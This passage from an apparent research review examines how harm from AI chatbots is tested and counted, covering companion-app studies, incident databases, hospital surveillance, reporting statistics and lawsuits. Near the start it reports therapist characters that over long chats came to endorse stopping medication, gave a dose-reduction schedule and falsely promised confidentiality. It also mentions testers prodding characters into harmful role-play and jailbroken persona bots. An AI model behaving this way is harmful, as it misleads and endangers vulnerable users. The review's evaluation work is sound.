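When the user first mentioned stopping the medication, at the 48th message, one therapist character asked about side effects and whether the user had spoken to a doctor. At the 68th, it recommended coming off slowly with a doctor's guidance. At the 97th, it supplied a schedule for reducing the dose, and it later suggested forgetting professional advice "for a moment". The psychiatrist character stayed cautious for longer. Around the 92nd message it still offered to help the user talk to their psychiatrist, but by about the 149th it praised the decision to stop and offered to plan it. A tester who stopped after 100 messages would have missed the change in the psychiatrist character.

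The other three characters did not produce such plans. All five promised to keep the conversation confidential, but Character.AI's terms allow the company to share user data with third parties.

The test is small, with one researcher, one invented patient and one conversation per character. The replies late in the conversations would fail an ordinary safety test on their own, so this isn't an example of harm without a bad reply. It is good evidence for longer tests, and an evaluator could run some of those on a bare model, but they would leave out what the product adds. One character's profile described it as a licensed therapist, while a notice under the text box told users to treat everything as fiction. The platform also sent emails announcing that "Therapy bot" had sent the user a message.

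### Building tests from incidents

Testers who invent a user must decide what that user will talk about. In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) takes the topics from expert advice and past events.

Kong first read five guides to the risks of AI for children, from the American Psychological Association, Common Sense Media and the Safe AI for Children Alliance. Kong then searched two incident databases by keyword and found about 250 reports, of which 90 were relevant. From the guides and reports, Kong derived six categories of risk: education, exploitation, harmful content, mental health, privacy and relationships. Most of the incidents fitted categories that the experts had already named, which Kong attributes to the databases tending to record extreme cases.

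To test the method, Kong took 13 education incidents in which someone had interacted with an AI system. Given the title and description of each incident, a small language model wrote five harmful requests that a student might have made. Kong added 65 safe prompts to the resulting 65 unsafe ones, then tested whether three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's filter for screening conversations, could tell the two apart. They caught between 48% and 51% of the unsafe prompts. All three failed to flag a request to find the answers to science questions before an exam.

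That result is less alarming than it looks, because 37 of the 65 unsafe prompts concerned cheating, and a company might reasonably not want a safety filter to block homework requests. Kong acknowledges that vague definitions of "unsafe" are a key difficulty. The experiment also tested filters one prompt at a time, a weakness that Ibrahim and colleagues criticize.

The method would suit companion apps better if evaluators turned each incident into a whole conversation, with a persona and a history, and ran it on the finished product. They could draw on the 1,331 child-related incidents that another study has collected. But unreported incidents would still be missing, and slow changes in a person's life are probably among the least likely to reach a database.

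### Changing products and uneven results

A product test can go out of date quickly. Common Sense Media assessed teenagers' accounts on Character.AI in April 2025, and in November the company barred under-18s from open-ended chat. The service ran on the company's own models when it was assessed, but has since come to rely more on open ones. According to its 2023 terms, Replika hosted and trained its own models, but by March 2026 its terms indicated that it used other companies' models. Apps can also disappear. Common Sense Media tested five AI therapy apps for a report in May 2026, and CNBC's *Some AI mental health apps are harmful for kids, says report* noted that two of them no longer seemed to be available.

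Advocates can answer that a written script makes a test easy to repeat, and that companies update closed models too. A dated result also records what a company was selling that day, which may be all a court or regulator needs. It is less useful to a parent who reads an old rating and cannot tell whether the app still works the same way.

Evaluators can often learn little about one product by testing another. For *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists carried out more than 3,100 exchanges with the five therapy apps, covering 13 conditions. The risk ratings in Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) ranged from "minimal" for Sonar and "low" for Alongside to "unacceptable" for Wysa, so the label "therapy app" is not enough to judge a product's risk.

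This variation is a reason to test products one by one, but that would take a lot of work, since one survey found 489 companion apps. Researchers can reduce the work by running the same test on many services, as they have done with a benchmark covering 16 platforms. Some findings do recur. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues studied had dark patterns and highly human-like characters. Common Sense Media tested only a handful of social companion apps, however, so its advice that teenagers avoid all of them is a precaution that goes beyond its test results.

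### Well-known apps and leading questions

Product testers tend to pick popular products. Rauh and colleagues chose the most-used apps that met their criteria, and Hengesbach and Winters chose heavily used characters. Common Sense Media's *AI products need a key benchmark* describes a policy of testing what children use most. This is sensible if the aim is to cover as many hours of use as possible, but it can produce the same coverage error as the online health survey. If obscure apps have weaker safeguards and together attract many users, testing only popular apps will make the market look safer than it is.

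Testers can also make a product look worse than it is by how they choose and steer conversations. For ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15 on Character.AI. They first talked for 15 minutes with each of 50 characters that had at least 5,000 previous interactions. They dropped the 24 that gave perfunctory or repetitive replies and held longer conversations with the other 26. In some of these conversations, the researchers raised sensitive topics themselves. Common Sense Media likewise acknowledges in *Social AI Companions* that some characters hesitated repeatedly before testers prodded them into illegal sexual role-play.

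Common Sense Media compares its approach to crash-test ratings for cars, and the comparison is a fair defence of some prodding. Engineers crash cars on purpose because drivers sometimes crash by accident. The defence depends on whether real users write anything like the tester's prompts. A patient unhappy with an antidepressant might easily type "maybe I should stop taking these meds", as Hengesbach and Winters' tester did. Rauh and colleagues did hardly any prodding, and any new customer could see most of what they recorded. The defence is weaker where testers kept pushing until the safeguards failed, unless they also report how much pushing it took.

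### From a transcript to a rate

The researchers posing as children logged 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours, or one every four and a half minutes. They classed 296 of these as grooming or sexual exploitation. These figures don't show how often children are harmed, because the researchers counted replies and didn't measure injury to any child. The testers were also adults, and they had excluded the less talkative characters.

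Small samples add to the uncertainty. Two of Hengesbach and Winters' five characters produced plans for coming off medication. Even if the five had been a random sample of such characters, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 5% to 85%. All five promised confidentiality, so the same calculation gives a firmer result, a true share of at least 48%. *Social AI Companions* describes many disturbing replies without giving the number of attempts, so readers can't make a similar estimate. The 3,100 exchanges with therapy apps are a better basis for estimating how often each app fails, at least on the prompts the testers chose.

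One transcript is enough for some purposes. A single false promise of confidentiality shows that a product can mislead its users about privacy, and the company can fix the fault without knowing how often it occurs. But testers posing as users cannot determine whether Replika or ChatGPT does more harm per hour, because they cannot find out what happens to real users.

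## The case for measuring harm in the population before choosing what to test

Neither frontier tests nor product tests measure how many people use each system or how many it harms. Proponents of measuring first therefore regard any choice of what to test as a guess. They propose surveillance in the public-health sense, which means continuously counting harm in a defined population. Health agencies count influenza cases and lawnmower injuries this way and use the counts to decide what to investigate.

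Most published proposals stop short of saying that harm should be measured before tests are chosen. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether doctors should treat "AI psychosis" as a distinct illness, calls surveillance after release "equally necessary" because tests before release cannot anticipate every harm. The stronger claim holds only if counts of harm would be good enough to guide the choice of tests.

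### Why a count of incidents is not enough

Several databases already collect incidents involving AI, mostly from the news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count from such a source mixes together three quantities:

*recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms that someone reports*

If recorded chatbot incidents double in a year, people may be using chatbots more, each hour of use may be causing more harm, or journalists may be reporting a larger share of incidents.

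Self-driving cars are a rare case where we can check how much this matters, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12). The paper also used the same rules to assign each month in both sources to a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

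The mileage figures were also needed to tell whether cars were safer or just driven less. Recorded incidents stayed roughly flat, but incidents per mile appeared to fall, although the decline was not statistically significant.

Chatbots have no equivalent of the mileage reports. Companies hold logs of their own users, but *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) compares relying on these logs to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. National surveys include non-users, and one found that 57% of American adults use generative AI for at least one personal purpose. But Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health. Use of downloaded models is even harder to measure because no company logs it. For deepfake software, Abraham and colleagues had to use GitHub stars, which developers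 give to projects they like as bookmarks.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate a chatbot harm rate from public figures. They estimated that American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. By these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, they gave a 59% probability that use was growing while the rate fell, and about 10% that the rate was rising while use grew or held steady.

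However, Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of conversations from the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning, and the failure rate from OpenAI's own tests on difficult conversations. They applied both figures to every chatbot, so Character.AI and ChatGPT have the same harm rate by assumption. The estimate may describe the trend for ChatGPT fairly well, but it can't help anyone choose between testing ChatGPT and testing a companion app. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for character platforms, which would need data that those platforms have not published.

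### Who would do the counting

The proposals for better data differ mainly over who should report. *An Echo Chamber of One* proposes adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients and doctors report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* proposes a public register open to health professionals, users and their families. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) would make companies responsible for sharing anonymised cases with researchers and health authorities. An advocate quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* wants reporting to the American government to be compulsory for deaths and other serious events, and voluntary for near misses.

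Parikh and colleagues want registries of exposure as well as harm. They observe that governments require drug companies and polluters to report data that independent researchers can use, whereas AI companies control most of the data needed to study their products.

Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, thinks health providers' records are probably the best source of representative data, because providers see patients whether or not anyone complains to a company or a newspaper. The United States already has a system that uses such records to track harm from ordinary products.

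### Counting injuries in a sample of hospitals

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has run the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) for about fifty years. CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions* describes a random sample of about 100 hospitals, drawn from more than 5,000 with emergency departments. The commission first sorts the hospitals into five strata, four by size and one for children's hospitals. Roughly 70 hospitals now report, and 14 states have none (CPSC, 2026).

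Each day a coordinator reads the hospital's emergency records, picks out injuries involving consumer products, and gives each product a code. A riding mower has a different code from a walk-behind one. The coordinator adds a short account of what happened, and the commission sometimes interviews the patient or a relative later.

The commission then weights the cases. If a stratum contained 1,000 hospitals and 20 of them were in the sample, each case from those 20 would represent about 50 cases nationally. Adding up the weights gives the national estimate. In a commission filing on omb.report, a website that carries federal paperwork, 6,099 sampled toy injuries became an estimated 184,621, so each sampled case represented about 30 on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from 142,012 to 227,229. It accounts for chance variation from sampling hospitals, but not for injuries that never reached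 a hospital or were miscoded.

An AI version of NEISS would need product codes for chatbots, and staff would have to ask patients about chatbot use and record the answers. It would also need to cover self-harm. A broader branch of NEISS, the All Injury Program, included suicide attempts until staff cuts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ended it in April 2025 (Carrier Management, 2025). The commission is now replacing NEISS with NEISS-R, which it expects to have fully running by early 2027. The new system will screen records of self-harm, but the commission's acting chairman described the purpose as finding product-related injuries such as carbon monoxide poisonings (Route Fifty, *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records*, 2026).

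The product code is the weakest part of this approach. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, finds that use is high but that patients often don't tell their clinicians about it. Clinicians who do hear about it may record too little. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* warns that a note such as "uses ChatGPT" is of little use, and recommends recording how long the patient uses it, for what, and with what effect. A coder can't tell from the note "talks to an AI" whether the patient uses Replika or Gemini.

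Danish researchers have shown both the promise of medical records and this weakness. They searched the psychiatric records of a region with about 1.4 million residents for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. PsyPost reports that the search covered nearly 54,000 patients and more than ten million notes written between September 2022 and June 2025. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that it found 38 patients whose illness seemed to have worsened because of chatbots, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

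That is about one patient in 1,400, a rate that no collection of news stories can provide. But it is a minimum, because the search could find only what staff had written down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who worked on the study, told Healthcare in Europe that growing awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase in such notes over time. The search terms also favoured one product. A note that said only "Replika" would not have matched, so the study cannot show how much of the harm came from companion apps.

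A hospital sample would also contain too few cases to measure harm from small apps reliably, even if staff recorded every app's name. CPSC's website withholds any estimate below 1,200 injuries or based on fewer than 20 sampled cases, because the commission considers such figures unstable. If each sampled case carried the average weight for toys, an app that caused 300 emergency visits a year would produce about ten sampled cases, too few for a published estimate. A shared code for all small companion apps would help, since twenty such apps would together produce about 200 cases. Evaluators would then know whether the class deserved testing, but not which app to test first.

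Many harms never lead to an emergency department visit. For example, someone who grows dependent on a chatbot over months may lose a job or a marriage.

### Voluntary reports and the reporting odds ratio

Drug regulators face similar problems and rely partly on voluntary reports. Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies*, list the American systems, including the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System. They note that the side effects of psychiatric drugs are often subjective, slow to appear and hard to separate from the illness being treated. The same difficulties arise when a depressed person confides in a chatbot.

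A small list of this kind already exists for chatbots. The Human Line Project, a support group, set up an online form where people could describe harm to their own or someone else's mental health. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 usable reports from August 2025 to February 2026. ChatGPT appeared in 126 reports, Character.AI in 15 and Replika in one. People reported social isolation in 57% of cases, a broken relationship in 33% and a lost job in 17%. An emergency department would mostly miss these outcomes.

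Those counts do not show that ChatGPT is more dangerous than Replika. Morrin and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may appear in more reports because of its market share, and they present the reports as an early signal that cannot establish how common the harm is or what caused it.

When drug-safety analysts don't have a figure for total use, they compare reports across products to find one whose reports mention a particular harm unusually often. The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio, which is calculated from a four-cell table. In this invented example, the product is a companion app and the harm is emotional dependence.

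| | Reports of dependence | Reports of any other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reports naming the app | *a* = 30 | *b* = 70 |
| Reports naming any other chatbot | *c* = 90 | *d* = 810 |

*reporting odds ratio = (a/b) / (c/d) = (30/70) / (90/810) = 3.9*

The odds that a report concerns dependence are 3.9 times as high for this app as for other chatbots. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval comes from the same four cells:

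*ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)*

Converted back from logarithms, it runs from 2.4 to 6.2. An analyst would therefore treat the app as worth investigating for dependence.

This method needs only one widely used form, with standard names for products and harms, and enough reports to fill the cells. The Human Line Project's form for relatives already has boxes for ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI, and space to name others.

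The ratio compares the mix of complaints and is almost useless for comparing the total amount of harm, which is a serious limitation for anyone choosing what to test. If the app became ten times as harmful in every respect, so that *a* rose to 300 and *b* to 700, the ratio would still be 3.9, so an app that caused an average mix of harms at a terrible rate would look ordinary.

This also has the advantage that a product will not look worse just because its users complain more about everything. Publicity about one harm, however, can distort the ratio. If news coverage led ChatGPT users to send 180 more reports of dependence, *c* would rise from 90 to 270 and the companion app's ratio would fall from 3.9 to 1.3. The app would no longer stand out, although nothing about it had changed. Drug-safety analysts call this masking, and it is likely to be severe where one product supplies two-thirds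 of the reports, as ChatGPT does in Morrin and colleagues' data.

Voluntary reports are therefore more useful for deciding what to look for in a product than for ranking products. If several reports describe dependence, an evaluator could run a month-long test in which the user repeatedly tries to leave, when they might otherwise have tested requests for weapons.

### Estimating the cases that nobody recorded

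Hospitals and voluntary forms both miss cases. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases they miss. Biologists use it to count fish by marking a first catch, releasing it, and seeing how many fish in a second catch carry a mark.

Suppose one list contains 200 cases of chatbot harm, another contains 150, and 30 cases appear on both. If the second list is a fair sample of all cases, the first list has caught about 30 in every 150 of them, or 20%. Its 200 cases are then a fifth of the total, which must be about 1,000:

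*estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000*

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the lengths of the lists, and *m* is the number of cases that appear in both. Together the lists contain 320 different cases, so about 680 are missing from both.

The calculation works only if the two lists cover the same place and period, someone can recognise the same case on both, and appearing on one list doesn't change a case's chance of appearing on the other. AI incident lists badly violate the last condition because they draw on the same news stories. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found that 71 articles described only 36 separate cases. If two databases both include the famous cases, their overlap might be 90 instead of 30. The formula would then give a total of 333, missing two-thirds of the true cases.

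In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued failures of AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates. They warn that the duplicates cannot be used to work out how many events went undisclosed, because the sources overlap and are not random samples.

Lists from hospitals and a public reporting scheme would be more independent. They would still share the severe cases, since a family that has been through a hospital admission is probably more likely to file a report. The estimate would again be too low, but it could serve as a minimum.

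Other errors push the estimate upwards. Morrin and colleagues received their reports with all identifying details removed, which protects the people involved but makes the reports hard to match with hospital records. If an analyst recognised only 15 of the 30 shared cases, the estimate would double to 2,000. Hardly anyone would appear on both a list of hospital patients and a coroner's list of people who died at home, so the formula would give a total that is far too large. With three or more lists, statisticians can correct for some of the dependence between lists.

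To guide testing, analysts would have to run the calculation separately for each class of product. The lists might share dozens of ChatGPT cases but none involving a small companion app. The formula would then divide by zero for that app and give no estimate of its unseen harm, which could be trivial or large.

### Objections to measuring first

Surveillance can be too slow for products that change every few months. In Abraham and colleagues' data, self-driving incidents were reported after an average delay of 170 days. Most of the harms that Morrin and colleagues could date began between April and September 2025, but their analysis appeared a year later, after OpenAI had released newer models. Counting can be much faster in a system like NEISS, where commission analysts begin reviewing cases on the day they arrive. But such a system takes years to build, and governments can dismantle it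 in weeks. Axios' *Accidental death data threatened by Trump CDC cuts* (2025) reported that the injury centre behind the All Injury Program had lost about 200 staff, and one advocate described its databases as "existing in name only". Evaluators should therefore keep testing on present guesses and revise them as data come in, rather than wait for good counts.

Privacy is a harder problem, and the remodelling of NEISS has shown how quickly privacy concerns can damage trust. Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* that the commission was pressing hospitals to give a contractor the names, addresses and diagnoses of all emergency patients, including people who had attempted suicide. The commission has since said that taking part is voluntary and that it will not receive patients' identities.

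Counting cases does not require all this information. NEISS worked for decades without names or addresses, and the commission followed up fewer than 1% of cases, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026). An AI register could likewise record just the product, age group, harm and a short description. But capture-recapture requires matching people across lists, so stronger privacy protections would make the estimate of unseen cases worse. Chatbot conversations can also reveal more than a record of a broken wrist, which is a good reason to keep transcripts out of a routine register.

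Critics can also dispute whether chatbots caused the recorded harm. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that nobody has established a causal link between chatbot use and psychiatric deterioration. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a single patient whose clinicians regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

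NEISS data have the same uncertainty. The system counts injuries "associated with (but not necessarily caused by)" a product, and the commission uses later investigations to look for causes. A similar approach would suit AI, with researchers using the count to decide where to look and slower studies to find out whether the product is to blame. Parikh and colleagues sketch one such study, which would follow adolescents with no history of depression for 12 months, record their chatbot use, and see who became depressed. Researchers would have to allow for the possibility that teenagers already at risk seek out chatbots, and for changes to the chatbot during the year.

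When a company changes its product for everyone at once, researchers can compare harm before and after. Morrin and colleagues note that the cluster of harm in mid-2025 came after an April update that OpenAI admitted had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and after ChatGPT gained memory across conversations that same month. They add that the cluster may just reflect growing use. Researchers could have checked this if they had a consistent count of harm over time and figures for use.

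Surveillance cannot count harms that have not happened, and this objection has no full answer. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method will not identify new ways for AI to cause harm. Reports of near misses would help a little. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* asks companies to share borderline cases, in which worrying use led to no reported harm, because they may contain early warnings. But such reports help with harms that develop out of smaller ones, such as a delusion that deepens over weeks. Evaluators would still have to test whether models can help build biological weapons, since a first attack may come without any near misses.

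## Which systems incident databases and lawsuits name

Information about which AI systems have hurt people comes mostly from databases of news stories and from lawsuits, because no hospital system yet counts chatbot injuries as NEISS counts lawnmower injuries. Both sources usually name a product, and ChatGPT and Character.AI keep recurring in chatbot cases. Small companion apps built on open-weight models seldom appear. They may do little harm, or people may not be recording the harm they do.

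### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers to send in news articles, court filings and other documents. Its editors decide which of these describe a specific event in which an AI system played an important part in harm or a near miss. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Editors normally leave out benchmark failures and general criticism of a product. They give each event one entry and attach later reports to it, so a lawsuit over a death that is already in the database does not usually add to the count.

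When Mengesha and colleagues checked in 2026, the AIID contained 1,460 incidents. It had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named people. Most contributors send in articles they happen to come across, so the database's contents depend on what newspapers cover and what a fairly small group reads.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then discard events that involve no AI harm. The models sort the rest into "incidents", where harm occurred, and "hazards", where it plausibly could. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, so later articles are likely to become separate entries. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in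 it.

One OECD entry, *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025), covers a hearing about two deaths that had already led to lawsuits. Another, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), covers OpenAI's decision to retire a model after eight suits. A third, *Study Finds AI Chatbots Causing Addiction-Like Harm Among U.S. Teens* (2026), covers research on teenagers who struggled to stop using Character.AI, Replika and Kindroid.

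Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They got 77 matches for 2025, but only three distinct cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns. For 2024, they got eight matches, which left one distinct case.

The same search of the AIID found 12 matching entries for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of that total came from two entries, one about OpenAI's own figures for users who show signs of suicidal thinking and one about a survey of harmful chatbot characters. This is a different problem, because counting entries can give one death the same weight as many thousands of conversations.

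The other database that researchers often use is AIAAIC, an independent repository that Charlie Pownall started in 2019. Its initials stand for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, so its scope is wider than harm. All three databases rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

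### Counts by company

The databases do not reliably rank companies. The best available figures come from an early version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies AIID entries. Among incidents involving the ten most frequently named developers, OpenAI accounted for 14% and Meta for 10%. In almost half of all incidents, nobody had identified the developer.

According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker now covers 1,600 incidents. Many have little to do with chatbots harming their users. The largest group in MIT's *Incident overview* involves malicious actors, mainly people who use AI for fraud and scams.

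Atherton and McGregor warn against using such counts to compare how safe companies are. A company with many products tends to have more entries, and totals can change when editors merge or relabel records.

The AI Incident Database's *Character.ai* page links the platform to at least eleven incidents, but this total mixes different kinds of reports. Three concern particular teenagers whom the platform allegedly harmed. A fourth is a warning from the American Psychological Association that seems to describe two of the same teenagers. Others concern imitations of dead people, characters modelled on school shooters, and a complaint about unlicensed therapy that also names Meta.

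The entries also differ in whom they list as the "deployer", meaning whoever put the system to use. The entry for one teenager's death lists the company, while the entry for another's lists the boy who died. A count of Character.AI's incidents by deployer would miss the second death.

### 1,331 incidents involving children

In the most detailed study to combine the three databases, Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents in which AI had plausibly harmed someone under 18 or created a credible risk of doing so. Of these, 47 came from the AIID, 141 from AIAAIC and 1,143 (86%) from the OECD monitor, which is the most automated of the three. The researchers excluded duplicates but acknowledge that the databases may have recorded related events separately.

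Two researchers coded each incident. They chose one main failure, the one most directly involved in the harm, and usually one type of harm to the child.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Share | Largest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and governance | 779 | 59% | Breaking the norms of a setting, such as a school (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) |
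| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

Sexualisation was the most common type of harm, with 316 incidents. Together with sexual exploitation, which had 131, it made up a third of the collection. There were 79 incidents of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm.

Jiao and colleagues checked the coding by comparing the two researchers' separate answers on 150 randomly chosen incidents. Agreement was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Firm conclusions usually require agreement above 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues call every finding about failures provisional.

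The broad totals may be more reliable than that suggests. The coders had the most trouble deciding whether a case broke social norms or official rules, and whether misuse was improper or malicious, but neither decision changes which row of the table the case falls in.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that tests of models cannot by themselves anticipate the harms that people most often report for children. Their coding, with its ratio of 779 to 196, supports this less strongly than it appears to. For example, Snap's chatbot, My AI, discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. They class this case as a breach of norms rather than a model defect, but an evaluator could have found the fault by telling the model that the user was 13 and asking about the same topics.

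Counting only one failure per case also affects the study's totals. The study includes the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to a Character.AI character. The coders attributed his death to excessive reliance or misleadingly human-like design. They mention that the product also failed to direct him to help in a crisis, but the totals leave this out. A coder who focused on the character's replies might have classified his death under model behaviour.

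Many of the incidents would not come up in any chatbot test. The collection includes a school security system that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, a robotaxi that did not stop for a school bus, and TikTok's recommendations of suicide-related videos. The OECD monitor has also logged harm from Meta's recommender systems. These cases add to the totals but can't be used to judge whether evaluators have chosen the right chatbots.

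Jiao and colleagues do not compare benchmark scores with incidents, despite their paper's title. To show that systems that did well on benchmarks went on to hurt children, they would need to know which model was involved in each incident and how it scored. They did not record who made or deployed the systems, so their data also cannot show what share of the harm came from open-weight models.

Excessive reliance or misleadingly human-like design, the category closest to concerns about companion apps, was the main failure in 146 incidents (11%). The true share is probably higher, because dependence grows in private and rarely produces an event that journalists can report.

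### The models behind the chatbot cases

One of the earliest well-known deaths best fits the claim about open-weight persona apps. In 2023 a Belgian man killed himself after about six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai. His widow blamed the chatbot. Chai had fine-tuned the model behind Eliza from GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI.

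Character.AI's best-known cases involve a persona but not an open model. Juliana Peralta, who was 13, died in November 2023 after three months of daily conversations with a character called Hero. Setzer died the following February. At the time of both deaths, the company was still using models it had trained itself, and it began relying on DeepSeek and Llama later. Testing Llama in 2023 would not have tested the model that either teenager was using.

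Other persona products use large companies' closed models. An AI Incident Database entry from March 2025 describes at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promoted eating disorders or self-harm, or sexualised minors. People had put them on platforms including Character.AI, Chub AI and JanitorAI. According to the entry, the chatbots, some jailbroken or custom-built, used APIs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Another entry concerns children's toys, some of which reportedly contained OpenAI models. The database's *OpenAI* page includes an older case in which players manipulated a text game that ran on GPT-3 into producing sexual material about children.

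Incident databases and lawsuits also name the assistants themselves. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* describes the suit as the first to accuse the company of wrongful death. By February 2026 OpenAI faced eight suits over GPT-4o. More recent AIID entries concern the suicide of a web developer in Montreal and the death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, whose parents sued in California. In March 2026 a father brought a similar suit against Google over his adult son's conversations with Gemini.

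ChatGPT also appears in cases where the victims were not its users. Families of people killed at Florida State University in April 2025 allege that the accused gunman used it to discuss mass shootings and firearms. After a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, OpenAI said it had earlier banned the suspect's account over violent chats.

| Model behind the product | Examples | Would frontier tests have included the model? |
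|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, fine-tuned by the app's maker | Chai | No |
| App maker's own model | Character.AI in 2023 and 2024 | Unlikely |
| Another company's closed model | Harmful characters that used APIs; some AI toys | Often, but without the persona |
| Large company's model in its own assistant | ChatGPT, Gemini | Yes |

The bottom row fits poorly with the view that harm goes unnoticed because evaluators test the wrong companies' models. OpenAI's standard tests already covered suicide and self-harm, though not yet emotional reliance. If the allegations are true, the tests covered the right model but missed some of what it did over weeks of conversation. Testing small apps as well would not have corrected that.

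### What courts have decided

Nearly everything in these cases is still an allegation. The AIID's editors use words such as "allegedly" until a court or regulator makes a formal finding or a company admits what happened. They keep these words after a settlement in which the company admits nothing.

The most important ruling so far came in a suit that Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, brought against Character.AI, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy, so the ruling did not determine why Setzer died.

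Conway's ruling did affect how such cases can be argued. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. She also let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product, but only in claims about its design, not the ideas its characters expressed. Product testers draw a similar distinction between an app's layers and the text its model produces. Google also had to answer claims, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component.

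Mengesha and colleagues cite a January 2026 CNN report that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits over harm to teenagers. Dismissals followed in October, and no jury heard the evidence.

State governments have also sued Character.AI, starting with Kentucky in January 2026. Under consumer-protection law, a state can argue that a company misled or endangered its customers in general, without proving what caused one person's death. These suits may therefore reveal more about how the product worked than about whom it injured.

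On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating while it deals with its debts. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company is looking for a buyer, and Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property.

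The bankruptcy shows that the company was in trouble, but not that the families' claims were true. It may also make the truth harder to establish, because a bankruptcy filing in the United States normally pauses private lawsuits against the company. States can usually still enforce their own laws.

The cases against OpenAI are also unproven. OpenAI denies responsibility for the Florida shooting, and the accused man has pleaded not guilty. In the Canadian case, some of the facts come from OpenAI, which says it did not tell the police about the account it had banned because it saw no credible, imminent threat. The remaining dispute is about what the company should have done.

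None of the AIID entries on these deaths reports that a court has found a chatbot company liable. Courts have made findings about chatbots on simpler questions. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American court found that legal precedents ChatGPT had supplied to a lawyer did not exist. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, but for producing obscene material, not for injuring a user.

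### Sexual image tools

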